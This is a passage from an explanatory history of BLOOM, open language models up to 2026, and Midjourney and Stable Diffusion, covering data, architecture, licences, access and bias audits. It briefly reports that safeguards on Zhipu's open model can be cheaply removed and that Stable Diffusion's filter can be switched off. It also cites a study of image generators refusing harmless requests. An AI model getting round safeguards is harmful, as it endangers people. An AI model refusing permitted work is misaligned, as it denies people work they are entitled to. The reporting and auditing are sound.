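On July 12, 2022, less than two months after Google declined to release Imagen, a research collaboration called BigScience released BLOOM, a language model that anyone could download. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, and can write in dozens of languages. Researchers studied it widely, but few other people used it.

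### Who built BLOOM and who paid

In *BLOOM*, the project's own account, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) begin by objecting that most researchers had no part in developing large language models, because only rich organisations could afford to train them and most kept their models from the public. As a result, they argue, nearly all large models were trained mainly on English, and a few companies made choices that shape people's lives much as regulations do, but without consulting anyone. Before BigScience, EleutherAI, the collective behind GPT-J, was the only developer of such models outside China that was not a company.

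BigScience started with a French public grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a state-funded supercomputer. Hugging Face and French language researchers founded the project and soon opened it to others. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, the largest group from the United States. Registration only gave access to the project's communication channels, and a smaller number, in the hundreds, contributed directly to the model, the data or the tools. They included linguists, lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists as well as computer scientists, and worked in 30 groups under a shared ethical charter.

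### A corpus in 46 languages

BigScience built its own training corpus, ROOTS, from 498 datasets. ROOTS contains 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. The 46 include simplified and traditional Chinese as separate entries. The organisers began with eight of the world's most spoken languages. On the advice of language communities, they expanded from Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, spoken across much of sub-Saharan Africa, and from Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide the processing.

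The organisers wanted people to pick the sources because automatic selection had skewed other projects' datasets. For GPT-2, OpenAI kept web pages that Reddit users had linked to, which favoured American views. Another project's blocklist for pornography also removed text by gay and transgender people and text in African American English. BigScience instead held events with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, and LatinX in AI. Participants found 252 sources, at least 21 for each language category. These didn't provide enough text for a model of BLOOM's size, so 38% of the corpus came from OSCAR, a collection drawn from a public archive of web pages. Fluent speakers set the thresholds for filtering out spam and other text that wasn't written by people for people.

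Where it could, BigScience asked for permission from data providers, including the French newspaper *Le Monde* and the institute that manages S2ORC, a large collection of scientific papers. It had no practical way to ask everyone whose web pages were in OSCAR, but it removed personal details such as social security numbers from those pages. Outsiders could download 223 of the 498 datasets, and researchers could apply to study the rest. BigScience could not publish everything because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original owners.

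Le Scao and colleagues list the size of each language in BLOOM's training data. The sizes add up to about 1,614 gigabytes, of which English makes up 485 gigabytes, or 30%, and Yoruba 0.09 gigabytes, or about 0.006%.

| Language | Gigabytes | Share of ROOTS |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485.0 | 30% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261.0 | 16% |
| French | 208.2 | 13% |
| Spanish | 175.1 | 11% |
| Programming languages | 174.7 | 11% |
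| Arabic | 74.9 | 4.6% |
| Hindi | 24.6 | 1.5% |
| Catalan | 17.8 | 1.1% |
| Swahili | 0.24 | 0.015% |
| Yoruba | 0.09 | 0.006% |

The figures somewhat overstate the amount of Hindi text compared with English, since a Hindi letter normally takes three bytes and an English one takes one. African languages account for 22 of the 46 languages but less than 0.03% of the text. Chitumbuka, spoken in Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, about as much as a short book. Catalan has roughly 200 times as much text as Yoruba, although Yoruba has several times as many speakers. BigScience chose the languages, but the amount of text in each depended largely on what people had already put online.

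### Inside the model

BLOOM predicts one token at a time, as GPT-3 does, using a transformer with 70 layers. Each layer contains 112 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation with different parameters. Attention alone doesn't take account of how far apart two tokens are. Many models add a code for each position to its token. BLOOM uses a method called ALiBi, which lowers the score of an earlier token in proportion to its distance:

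score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d − m · (i − j)

The lists q_i and k_j come from the tokens at positions i and j, d is the length of each list, and m is a fixed number for each head. For head h of 112, m is 2^(−8h/112). In head 14, m is 0.5, so a token ten positions back has its score reduced by 5. Because the transformer turns scores into weights with an exponential, that token gets about 1/148 of the weight it would have without the penalty. In head 112, m is 1/256, and the same token keeps 96% of its weight. Some heads therefore give most weight to nearby words, while others draw on the whole text.

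BigScience chose ALiBi after it gave smoother training and better results than two common alternatives in models with 1.3 billion parameters. Le Scao and colleagues acknowledged that findings at that size might not hold at 176 billion.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also had to suit many languages. GPT-3 used GPT-2's tokenizer, which was made for English and cuts words in many other languages into small fragments. Text in those languages then takes more steps to process, and less of it fits into the model's limited input. BLOOM's vocabulary has 250,680 entries, about five times as many as GPT-2's. Its tokenizer starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, so it can represent any text, and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new entry. An early version stored entire web addresses as single tokens because they appeared so often in duplicated documents,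 so BigScience removed the repeated lines.

To check BLOOM's tokenizer, BigScience counted the tokens it used per word and compared the counts with those of tokenizers made for one language. The project aimed to stay within about 10% of the specialised tokenizers. BLOOM's tokenizer used 1.15 tokens per English word, the same as GPT-2's, and 1.17 per French word, fewer than the 1.30 of a French tokenizer. It used 1.18 per Hindi word, compared with 1.07 for a Hindi tokenizer. It missed the target for Arabic, using 1.34 tokens per word compared with 1.16 for an Arabic tokenizer.

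### The training run and its emissions

Training took about three and a half months on 384 graphics processors. One or two of them failed each week, but spare machines took over and the program saved its progress every three hours. Trial runs of a 104-billion-parameter model had broken down beyond recovery. The likely cause was a 16-bit number format that could not hold very large values. The engineers switched to another 16-bit format for BLOOM, which covers a much wider range with less precision, and the problem disappeared.

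ROOTS contains about 341 billion tokens, and BigScience had planned to use each once. During training, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published evidence that large models needed about 20 tokens per parameter, far more than developers had been using. BigScience added 25 billion repeated tokens, for a total of 366 billion, still only about two per parameter. By this standard, BLOOM was much too large for its data, and a smaller model trained on more text would have been better and easier to run.

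BigScience estimated that training BLOOM emitted 81 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent: 25 from the electricity used for training, 11 from manufacturing the equipment and 45 from the power the cluster used when idle. Most estimates of a model's carbon emissions count only the training electricity. The final training run caused about 37% of the project's total computing emissions, and trial runs, evaluation and other work caused the rest.

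Only the 25 tonnes can be compared with the figures for other models, which leave out the other emissions. Training GPT-3 emitted an estimated 502 tonnes, and training OPT, a model of the same size from Meta, emitted 70. BLOOM used more electricity than OPT (433 megawatt-hours against 324), but it was trained in France, where power is largely nuclear and emits 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with 231 for the grid that OPT used. On OPT's grid, training BLOOM would have emitted about 100 tonnes.

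### How well it worked

On HELM, a set of English tests that Stanford researchers ran on many models, BLOOM was roughly as accurate as the original GPT-3 but did worse than OPT. It also trailed newer models, including a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. In BigScience's own English tests, BLOOM matched or beat OPT when the prompt included one worked example, though on many of these tasks both models' average scores were close to chance.

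The comparison was clearer on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in which a solution counts only if it passes automatic tests. BLOOM solved 15.5% of the problems at the first attempt. GPT-NeoX, an EleutherAI model with 20 billion parameters, solved 15.4%, and the 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on code, solved 28.8%. With a hundred attempts per problem, BLOOM solved 55.5%, compared with 41.2% for GPT-NeoX and 72.3% for Codex.

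BLOOM's training in many languages should have helped it most with translation. Researchers score translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Given a single example, BLOOM scored 37.4 from Swahili into English, against 30.4 for M2M-100, a much smaller model that Meta had built for translation. From Yoruba into English it scored 4.1, which is close to useless, and M2M-100 did no better. BLOOM could even translate from Galician, which is not in ROOTS but closely resembles Portuguese. A language with no training data could fare better than one BigScience had deliberately included, if it resembled a language with plenty of data.

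Le Scao and colleagues attribute BLOOM's poor translation between Swahili and Yoruba to a lack of data, putting each language at under 50,000 tokens. That figure conflicts with their own table, which lists 90 megabytes of Yoruba, an amount that must contain many millions of tokens. A lack of data may still explain the results, because Yoruba made up a tiny share of the training data.

BLOOM also often kept writing after it had completed its task. In a test of translating informal English dialogues into French, it scored only 5.7 because of the extra text. When the researchers cut that text off, the score rose to 37.6. The translations were decent, but a user would have had to pick them out from the start of a longer, mostly unwanted text.

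### BLOOMZ

BigScience had a partial remedy. Earlier in the project, it had fine-tuned another model, T0, on many language tasks written as instructions. T0 then handled new kinds of task better than models ten times its size. The team fine-tuned BLOOM in the same way to make BLOOMZ, using xP3, a collection of 83 datasets in 46 languages. These covered 16 kinds of task, such as translation, summarising and answering questions. Fine-tuning used at most 13 billion tokens, under 4% of the amount in the original training, and the gains levelled off after the first one to six billion.

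The fine-tuning greatly improved performance on tasks it had not included. In one of these, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing is right 33% of the time. Without worked examples, BLOOM did little better than guessing, while BLOOMZ did much better in several languages. T0, which was trained only on English, did badly on the same multilingual tests.

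BLOOMZ was worse than BLOOM at writing code, however. It solved 12.1% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt, compared with BLOOM's 15.5%, probably because xP3 had few examples of writing code. Most of xP3's instructions also came from existing research datasets and had definite answers that a program can check, so they were rather different from requests for help with a letter or an argument.

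### What the licence allows

BigScience published BLOOM's code under an ordinary open-source licence and its weights under a Responsible AI License (RAIL). Anyone may run the model, alter it, and build and sell products based on it without paying, but they must follow 13 restrictions. These forbid, among other things, harassment, impersonation, spreading false information in order to harm people, giving medical advice, and predicting for the police who will commit a crime. Users who publish the model's text must also make clear that a machine wrote it. The restrictions carry over to modified versions, including a new model trained to imitate BLOOM's answers.

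By the usual definition, software is open source only if its licence permits every use, so BLOOM's weights do not qualify. Critics have practical reasons for insisting on this definition. A developer can combine ordinary open-source programs without asking what each customer will do with them, but a developer using a model under a RAIL licence has to check the list of banned uses and pass it on to customers. The restrictions can also block useful work. A clinic in a country with few doctors might want a model that explains test results in the local language, but the ban on medical advice makes no exception for it.

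Enforcement is harder still, because BigScience can't see what people do with a copy on their own computers. The licence is also unlikely to deter someone who plans to harass a neighbour. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) adds that custom licences are hard for ordinary users to understand and that the more complex ones are often hard to enforce.

Pistilli, Jernite and two colleagues (2023), in *Stronger Together*, defend such licences as a middle way between open and responsible innovation. All four took part in BigScience, so they were partly defending their own work. They argue that an ethical charter, a licence and technical documentation complement one another. A charter sets out a community's values but has no legal force. A licence can make some of those values legally binding, and the documentation gives users the facts about the model's limits that they need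 to comply.

This is a reasonable answer for companies and public bodies, which have lawyers and reputations and can be sued. It does little about anonymous abuse, the main worry with GPT-2. It is hard to tell whether the restrictions on BLOOM prevented much harm, because so few people could use the model.

### Free to download, hard to use

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, each of which takes two bytes in the usual 16-bit format, so its weights alone need 352 gigabytes of memory. The best graphics cards for home computers in 2022 had 24 gigabytes, so a hobbyist would have needed 15 of them just to hold the weights. BigScience's hosted version ran on 16 data-centre processors. BigScience also released five smaller versions, the largest of which has 7.1 billion parameters and needs only about 14 gigabytes. But that version solved just 7.7% of the HumanEval programming problems at the first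 attempt, half as many as the full model.

Irene Solaiman's six levels of release, from 2023, describe what a developer makes available. *Beyond Release*, by Solaiman and colleagues, distinguishes this from access, meaning whether people can use what is available. A completely open model can still be inaccessible to most people. The paper divides access into three parts: resourcing (the hardware and money a system requires), technical usability (the skill it requires), and utility (whether it does something the user needs, for instance in the user's own language).

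BLOOM did best on utility, at least for speakers of languages such as Arabic, Vietnamese or Portuguese that earlier models had neglected. It did badly on resourcing and not much better on usability. Even a hosted copy only continued text, as GPT-3 did, so a question might produce an answer or more questions. In BigScience's tests, results depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. When BLOOM was given one example and asked to translate English into French, the best prompt scored 34.2 and some others scored far lower. BLOOM had no simple chat interface, and BLOOMChat, a chatbot based on it, appeared only in May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT.

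Solaiman and colleagues write that easy interfaces greatly lower the barrier for people outside the field, and also for people with harmful aims and little skill. By this reasoning, a closed model with a good website can be more accessible, and more open to casual misuse, than one whose weights anyone can download.

Later open models were still expensive to run at full size. According to Solaiman and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, needs at least 11 data-centre processors in its original 16-bit form, which cost about $300,000 before the rest of the server. Storing each parameter in one byte reduces this to eight processors and $200,000, possibly with some loss of quality. The processors for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, cost about $256,000. Most users can avoid these costs by paying another company to run the model. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million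 tokens of output, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers have also trained small models to imitate large ones, and one from DeepSeek, with eight billion parameters, can run on a personal computer.

### Open language models in 2026

The closest successor to BLOOM is Apertus, from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Like BLOOM, it was trained on a public supercomputer. The current version, 1.5, came out on July 24, 2026, and CSCS (2026) presents it as the start of a publicly controlled alternative to commercial AI. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the first version came in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, under a permissive open-source licence. At two bytes per parameter, the two models take up about 16 and 140 gigabytes. Apertus was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages.

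Apertus's developers went further than BigScience in publishing the training data and in dealing with its owners. They leave out material whose owners have opted out of AI training, including, where possible, those who opted out afterwards, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. Version 1.5 accepts images and sound as well as text, and can take in up to 262,144 tokens at once, 128 times the length of the texts used to train BLOOM.

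Apertus has had some success, with more than four million downloads in its first year, according to *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, though the project's community manager also knew of at least 70 outside deployments and over a hundred modified versions, including one for Southeast Asian languages. But weaknesses on important tasks still made it less competitive. The developers say they only want to offer a model that organisations can inspect and trust, not to match the best commercial ones.

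The strongest open models are now Chinese. In autumn 2026, the French company Mistral released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that scored 38 on the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That made it the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China, but open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored higher (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*).

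In April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives began to investigate how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, use Chinese models. One question they examined was whether businesses have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's announcement of the results, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published their report on November 20. They found that companies were choosing Chinese models for their price, adaptability and quality, and that no American open model offered the same combination.

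Open models have come a long way since BLOOM. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts every day, and one of them summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has used 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operations for each. Neither company has paid the developers anything. Most people who chat with Airbnb's assistant presumably don't know that they are using an open model, or that it is Chinese. Airbnb's engineers and servers give these people the kind of access that BLOOM lacked.

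The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which published the report jointly with the China committee, compares the trend to American carriers buying Huawei network equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. A model may be harder to trace than a radio mast, since anyone can copy, modify and rename it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months.

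The comparison has limits. The committees themselves accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. They also cite reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to its most advanced models, but companies would keep the copies they already have and lose only future versions. Their point about misuse is stronger. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, could write complete programs for breaking into computer systems. It did so about as well as an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

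*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations, which include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring a list of the AI components in a product, and building up American open models. The chairmen thus object more to who makes the models than to open weights themselves.

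## July and August 2022: Midjourney and Stable Diffusion

On July 12, 2022, the day BigScience released BLOOM, the San Francisco company Midjourney opened its image generator to the public. Anyone could start using it within minutes, but only the company knew how it worked. Six weeks later, the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. People could download it as freely as BLOOM, but unlike BLOOM, it ran on a good home computer.

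### Learning to prompt in public

Midjourney worked through Discord, a chat service popular with video game players. A user typed the command "/imagine" and a prompt into a channel, and a program returned four pictures, any of which the user could enlarge. Many of these channels were public, so newcomers saw other people's prompts next to the results. Someone whose picture of a lighthouse looked dull might notice another user's prompt ending in "watercolour, evening light", add the same words and compare. DALL-E 2's users worked alone on OpenAI's website and had to discover such tricks themselves or read about them elsewhere.

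Midjourney sells subscriptions, and its founder, David Holz, said in August 2022 that the company was already profitable. He also said that artists used Midjourney to mock up ideas for clients before starting the work themselves. The Economist put a Midjourney picture on its cover in June, and the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera published a Midjourney comic in August. Another Midjourney picture won a prize at a state fair that summer, which set off a dispute about authorship.

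Midjourney has disclosed little about its models. It has used Google's AI processors for training since version 4, and it spent nine months training version 6 from scratch. Version 8.2 came with no description of its architecture, no public API and no downloadable weights, according to *Midjourney 8.2*, a guide from the video software maker VidMuse. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many parameters the model has or exactly which pictures it was trained on. Several lawsuits now concern the use of copyrighted pictures.

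| Version | First available | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | July 2022 | Arrived two weeks after the public opening |
| 5.2 | June 2023 | Extends a picture beyond its borders; from September, redraws a selected region |
| 6 | December 2023 | Better lettering, more literal reading of prompts |
| 6.1 | July 2024 | Web editor followed in August |
| 8 | March 2026 | Entirely new model, suited to long and specific prompts |
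| 8.2 | July 2026 | New default look, better adaptation to each user's taste |

Midjourney later added ways to steer the program without words. Users could upload one picture as a guide to style and another to keep a character recognisable from scene to scene. They could also rate pictures so that the program adapted to their taste. When version 8 appeared, Midjourney said it worked best with heavy use of these personal settings. It also warned that the new model might need entirely different prompts, so some of what users had learned since 2022 no longer applied.

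New versions of Midjourney sometimes still relied on older models. *Midjourney V8 Prompting* (Crosley, 2026), citing the company's compatibility chart, notes that early in August 2026 version 7 still produced the pictures when a version 8 user supplied a reference image of a person or object. On August 27 Midjourney began public tests of an editing model for version 8.2. The software company Powerdrill, quoting the announcement, reported that the model edits a picture from written instructions and accepts up to four reference images at once.

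### Diffusion on a compressed picture

Stable Diffusion grew out of academic work in Germany. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) wanted to make diffusion models usable by researchers with less computing power. Training the most powerful diffusion models often took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single data-centre processor. Generating 50,000 pictures took about five days, or nearly nine seconds each. Much of this computing went into detail that people can't see, because a model that works on pixels has to process every pixel at every step.

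The alternative, latent diffusion, compresses the picture first and removes noise from the compressed version, called the latent. The compression comes from an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks that the developers train before the diffusion model. An encoder E turns a picture x into a latent z, and a decoder D turns the latent back into a picture:

z = E(x), x̃ = D(z)

If training penalised only differences between pixels, the reconstructions would be blurry. Rombach and colleagues therefore also used an image-recognition network to compare its representations of the original and the reconstruction. They trained another network to distinguish reconstructed patches from real ones, and trained the decoder to make its patches harder to distinguish.

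Stable Diffusion's encoder turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels, which has 192 colour values (three per pixel), into four numbers. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with 786,432 colour values, becomes a latent of 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer. The first DALL-E replaced each block of the same size with a single code from a list of 8,192, and so lost more detail.

The diffusion model then trains on latents in the same way that other diffusion models train on pixels. Its inputs are the noisy latent z_t, the noise level t and the caption y, and training reduces the usual squared error:

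loss = average of |ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))|²

Here ε is the noise the program added, ε_θ is the network's estimate of that noise, and τ is a text network that turns each token of the caption into a list of numbers. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text network for τ.

The caption influences the picture through cross-attention, a variant of the attention operation in language models. Each position in the latent produces a query Q, each token of the caption produces a key K and a value V, and the network computes

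output = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of each query and key, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Suppose that for the prompt "a boat on a lake" a position near the bottom of the picture has a score of 3 with "lake", 1 with "boat" and 0 with each of the other words. It then takes 78% of its text information from "lake" and 11% from "boat". A position in the middle might do the reverse. This happens in several layers and at every denoising step, so different parts of the picture can follow different parts of the prompt.

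To make a new picture, the program starts with a latent of pure noise, so it doesn't need the encoder. It removes the noise over dozens of steps, guided by the prompt, then runs the decoder once. To rework an existing picture, the program compresses it with the encoder, adds a moderate amount of noise and removes the noise again, guided by a prompt. This can turn a rough sketch into something like a painting.

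DALL-E 2 starts with a 64 by 64 grid of actual pixels, so it needs two more diffusion models to generate the detail of the full-size picture. Stable Diffusion's latent already holds that detail in compressed form, so a single pass through the decoder produces the full-size picture.

To find the best amount of compression, Rombach and colleagues trained models that shrank each side of the image by factors from 1 (no compression) to 32, with the same number of parameters and training steps. Models with little or no compression learned slowly. At a factor of 32, too much of the picture was lost, and quality soon stopped improving. Factors from 4 to 16 worked well. After two million steps, the FID at a factor of 8 was 38 points better than without compression.

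In a test of filling in missing parts of pictures, shrinking each side by a factor of 4 left one-sixteenth as many positions to process, but the model ran only 3.7 times as fast at 256 by 256 pixels and 4.9 times as fast at 512 by 512. Rombach and colleagues also warned that the compression could limit tasks that need accuracy down to the pixel, and small lettering is an obvious example.

### Why a home computer was enough

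Stable Diffusion's noise-removing network has 860 million parameters, and its text network has 123 million. At four bytes each, these parameters take up about 4 gigabytes, while BLOOM's take up 352 gigabytes at two bytes each. The small latent also reduces the memory needed for intermediate results. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the first public version needed a total of 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which was available on many video game cards. It produced a picture in a few seconds.

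Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the Stable Diffusion project, and Stability AI supplied the computing power. Katherine Crowson, who had helped start the art scene around CLIP, was by then Stability AI's lead developer for generative AI. Training took 150,000 processor-hours and cost about $600,000, a modest sum for a model that competed with OpenAI's.

Before Stable Diffusion's release, more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million pictures a day with a hosted version, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. They averaged up to 170 pictures each per day, compared with 1.3 for DALL-E 2 users that autumn. The testers were presumably unusually enthusiastic, but price may also have mattered, since 170 pictures a day would have cost $5.61 at OpenAI's rate of 3.3 cents each.

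### Five billion captioned pictures

Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion pairs of pictures and captions from the web. LAION, a German non-profit that receives money from Stability AI, published it as a list of web addresses and captions. Google had trained Imagen partly on an earlier, smaller LAION collection.

Stable Diffusion's developers first trained the model on the pairs with English captions and on high-resolution pictures. For the last rounds they used about 600 million pictures that a program predicted people would rate at least 5 out of 10 for attractiveness. The program used CLIP embeddings and was trained on ratings from Stable Diffusion's early testers. The developers also left out pictures that probably had a visible watermark. These choices help explain why the results often looked polished, but they also gave a small group's taste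 a large influence on the model.

Because LAION had published its list, outsiders could examine it. Analysts traced 12 million of the pictures and found that about 47% came from 100 websites, with WordPress, Flickr and DeviantArt among the largest sources. Journalists at the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk found large amounts of private and sensitive data. Nobody outside OpenAI or Midjourney could check those companies' collections in this way.

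### Teaching the model a face or a style

People who download the weights can also change them. Within months, users had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to draw Japanese-style cartoons, produce medical images and generate pictures of sound that could be converted into music. Training on a large new collection of images was still demanding. One cartoon version needed at least 30 gigabytes of graphics memory to train, more than home graphics cards had.

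Two methods from 2022 could teach an image generator a new subject from only a handful of pictures. Textual inversion, from Tel Aviv University and the chip company Nvidia, leaves the model unchanged and learns a list of numbers that represents one invented word. Given several photographs of a teapot, the program adjusts these numbers until a prompt with the new word produces pictures of that teapot. The user can then ask for it on a beach or in the style of an old engraving. DreamBooth, from Google Research and Boston University, changes the model's parameters and can usually capture a subject more closely. Google kept Imagen closed but published DreamBooth, which hobbyists soon applied to Stable Diffusion.

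Both methods work as well for a person or an artist's style as for an object such as a teapot. A small business can keep the same mascot through a series of advertisements, and an illustrator can train a model on her own drawings. But other people can also train a model on her drawings, or on photographs of a person, without permission.

### Stereotypes in the first pictures

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues examined Stable Diffusion because all its components were open to study. They generated 100 pictures for each of ten descriptions, such as "a photo of the face of an attractive person", and for each of ten occupations. "Attractive" mostly produced faces with pale skin, blue eyes or long straight hair. "A terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards.

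The researchers compared the pictures of occupations with US labour statistics. To classify the generated faces, they used photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender. They averaged the CLIP embeddings of the photographs for each group and assigned each generated face to the group with the nearest average. By this measure, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% of software developers in the American workforce. All the generated flight attendants were women, although women were only a slight majority of real ones. Most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the generated chefs were white, although white people make up a larger share of real cooks than of real chefs.

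CLIP has biases of its own and could have sorted some faces wrongly. The measure also can't capture self-reported race. Sorting errors alone probably don't explain a gap as large as 99% against 56%, but the exact figure is uncertain.

Bianchi and colleagues found similar assumptions about objects. When a prompt named no place, 99% of front doors and 96% of kitchens were closer to the model's North American versions than to its Asian or African ones. Users couldn't always correct these defaults by changing the prompt. "A white poor person" still produced mostly darker-skinned faces, and "an African man and his mansion" produced a simple hut, though an ordinary Google image search returned a mansion.

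With OpenAI's diversity measures, DALL-E 2 showed people of various skin tones in most occupations, but it failed on requests that its developers had perhaps not considered. For "A disabled woman leading a meeting", it produced a picture in which the visibly disabled person was listening to someone else. The researchers deliberately looked for striking examples, so their study doesn't show how often everyday prompts go wrong.

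### What newer generators show

Later versions of Stable Diffusion have not steadily become fairer. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures with four versions, using 20 occupations and five wordings for each. On average, women hold about half the jobs in these occupations.

| Version | Pictures showing men | Women's share compared with US workforce | Pictures showing white people |
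|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points too low | 56.7% |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points too low | 57.1% |
| XL | 81.0% | 31.2 points too low | 60.7% |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points too low | 62.0% |

Some of these results are hard to reconcile with the earlier audit. Bianchi and colleagues found that every housekeeper was a woman, while Gupta and Brown found that 80% to 92% of cleaners were men. The two studies used different words for the job and different methods. Gupta and Brown used a face-analysis program to label the pictures, even where it could not clearly detect a face, and checked only 50 labels by hand. They also ran every version at 512 by 512 pixels, although the XL version was built for 1,024 by 1,024, which may partly explain its poor result.

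Leading commercial image generators depict white people by default. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave two systems four neutral prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", and requested 400 pictures per prompt from each system. A face-analysis program classified 95.9% of the people from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 96.9% of those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as white. Google's system produced 94% women, while OpenAI's produced 71% men. Small changes in wording had large effects on OpenAI's system, where "a human being" gave 99% men and "someone" gave 72.5% women.

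Race also remains a problem when a prompt offers clues. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) used surnames, occupations and places for which the US census gives the racial mix. It measured the mismatch as the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

where p_i is a group's share of the pictures and q_i its share in the census. The result is the fraction of pictured people who would have to belong to another group to make the two match. Flux Schnell, an open model, did best with 0.310, so almost a third of its people would have to change. Google's Imagen 4 Fast was close behind, but it showed too few Black people for every prompt where their real share was above 5%. A recent Stable Diffusion model, 3.5 Large Turbo, was the furthest from the census.

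Whether a generator exaggerates real-world bias also depends on which population researchers compare its images with. *BAFIS* (2026) found a strong male bias in Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and an even gender balance in DALL-E 3, but it found no general increase in bias relative to German labour statistics.

Bias also varies with the type of picture. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), four current models from OpenAI and Google showed more bias in storyboards and comics than in single photographs. *EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven models on emergency scenes and found that both the person in danger and the nearest bystander were usually men. A developer that corrects bias in portraits of chief executives may therefore leave much of it in other kinds of pictures.

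Some attempts to control what users see create new problems. Many commercial systems rewrite a prompt before generating the picture, usually without showing the user. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Baumann (2026) studied this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 with 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. Prompts set in the United States changed least, while those set in non-Western countries gained a narrow range of stereotypical details. Baumann then gave the original and rewritten prompts to models that don't rewrite them, and the rewritten prompts produced pictures with more stereotypes.

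Another response is to refuse the request. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of the requests in *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), including 44% of those about race, while GPT Image 2 refused only 0.3%. Google's system refused "Bangladesh's social environment toward women" every time, although the request contains nothing abusive. Refusals avoid some offensive pictures, but they also make harmless subjects harder to illustrate. They complicate comparisons between systems too, because each system produces pictures for a different set of prompts.

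### The case for open weights

These audits show one advantage of releasing a model. Outsiders can study a closed generator's pictures but have little control over how it makes them. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) covered 27 systems and could fix the random starting noise for the open ones, which lets other researchers repeat a result exactly. It had to test closed systems such as Midjourney as their owners offered them. Baumann's test of hidden rewriting also required models without that step.

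Another advantage of Stable Diffusion was that other people could add features, adapt it to their own needs and keep it running if Stability AI changed its prices or closed. Soon after the release, the programmer Simon Willison contrasted it with DALL-E: "they released the whole thing" (*Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, 2022). Programmers soon produced a version that needed only 2.4 gigabytes of graphics memory.

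Openness also limits the power of a few companies. Solaiman points out that large developers are concentrated in Western countries but their systems operate worldwide, so their judgement about acceptable content can override local values. Midjourney, for example, rejected prompts containing certain words, including "Allah", until 2023. It then switched to a system that considers the whole prompt and allows a portrait of China's leader Xi Jinping but not a picture of his arrest. Users who disagree with such a rule can complain or leave, or they can use an open model and set different rules.

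Open weights gave users control over what they did with Stable Diffusion, but much less over how it was made. Training it still required a sponsor who could pay $600,000, and its developers chose the data.

### The case against

The same freedom helps people who want to do harm. Stability AI included a program that checks finished pictures and removes unwanted ones, but users could adjust it or switch it off. The model also came with a RAIL licence, which has the weaknesses already described for BLOOM. Stability AI told users that ethical and legal use was "your responsibility". In a survey that Solaiman cites, about half the language researchers thought that professionals like themselves should be responsible for misuse of what they release.

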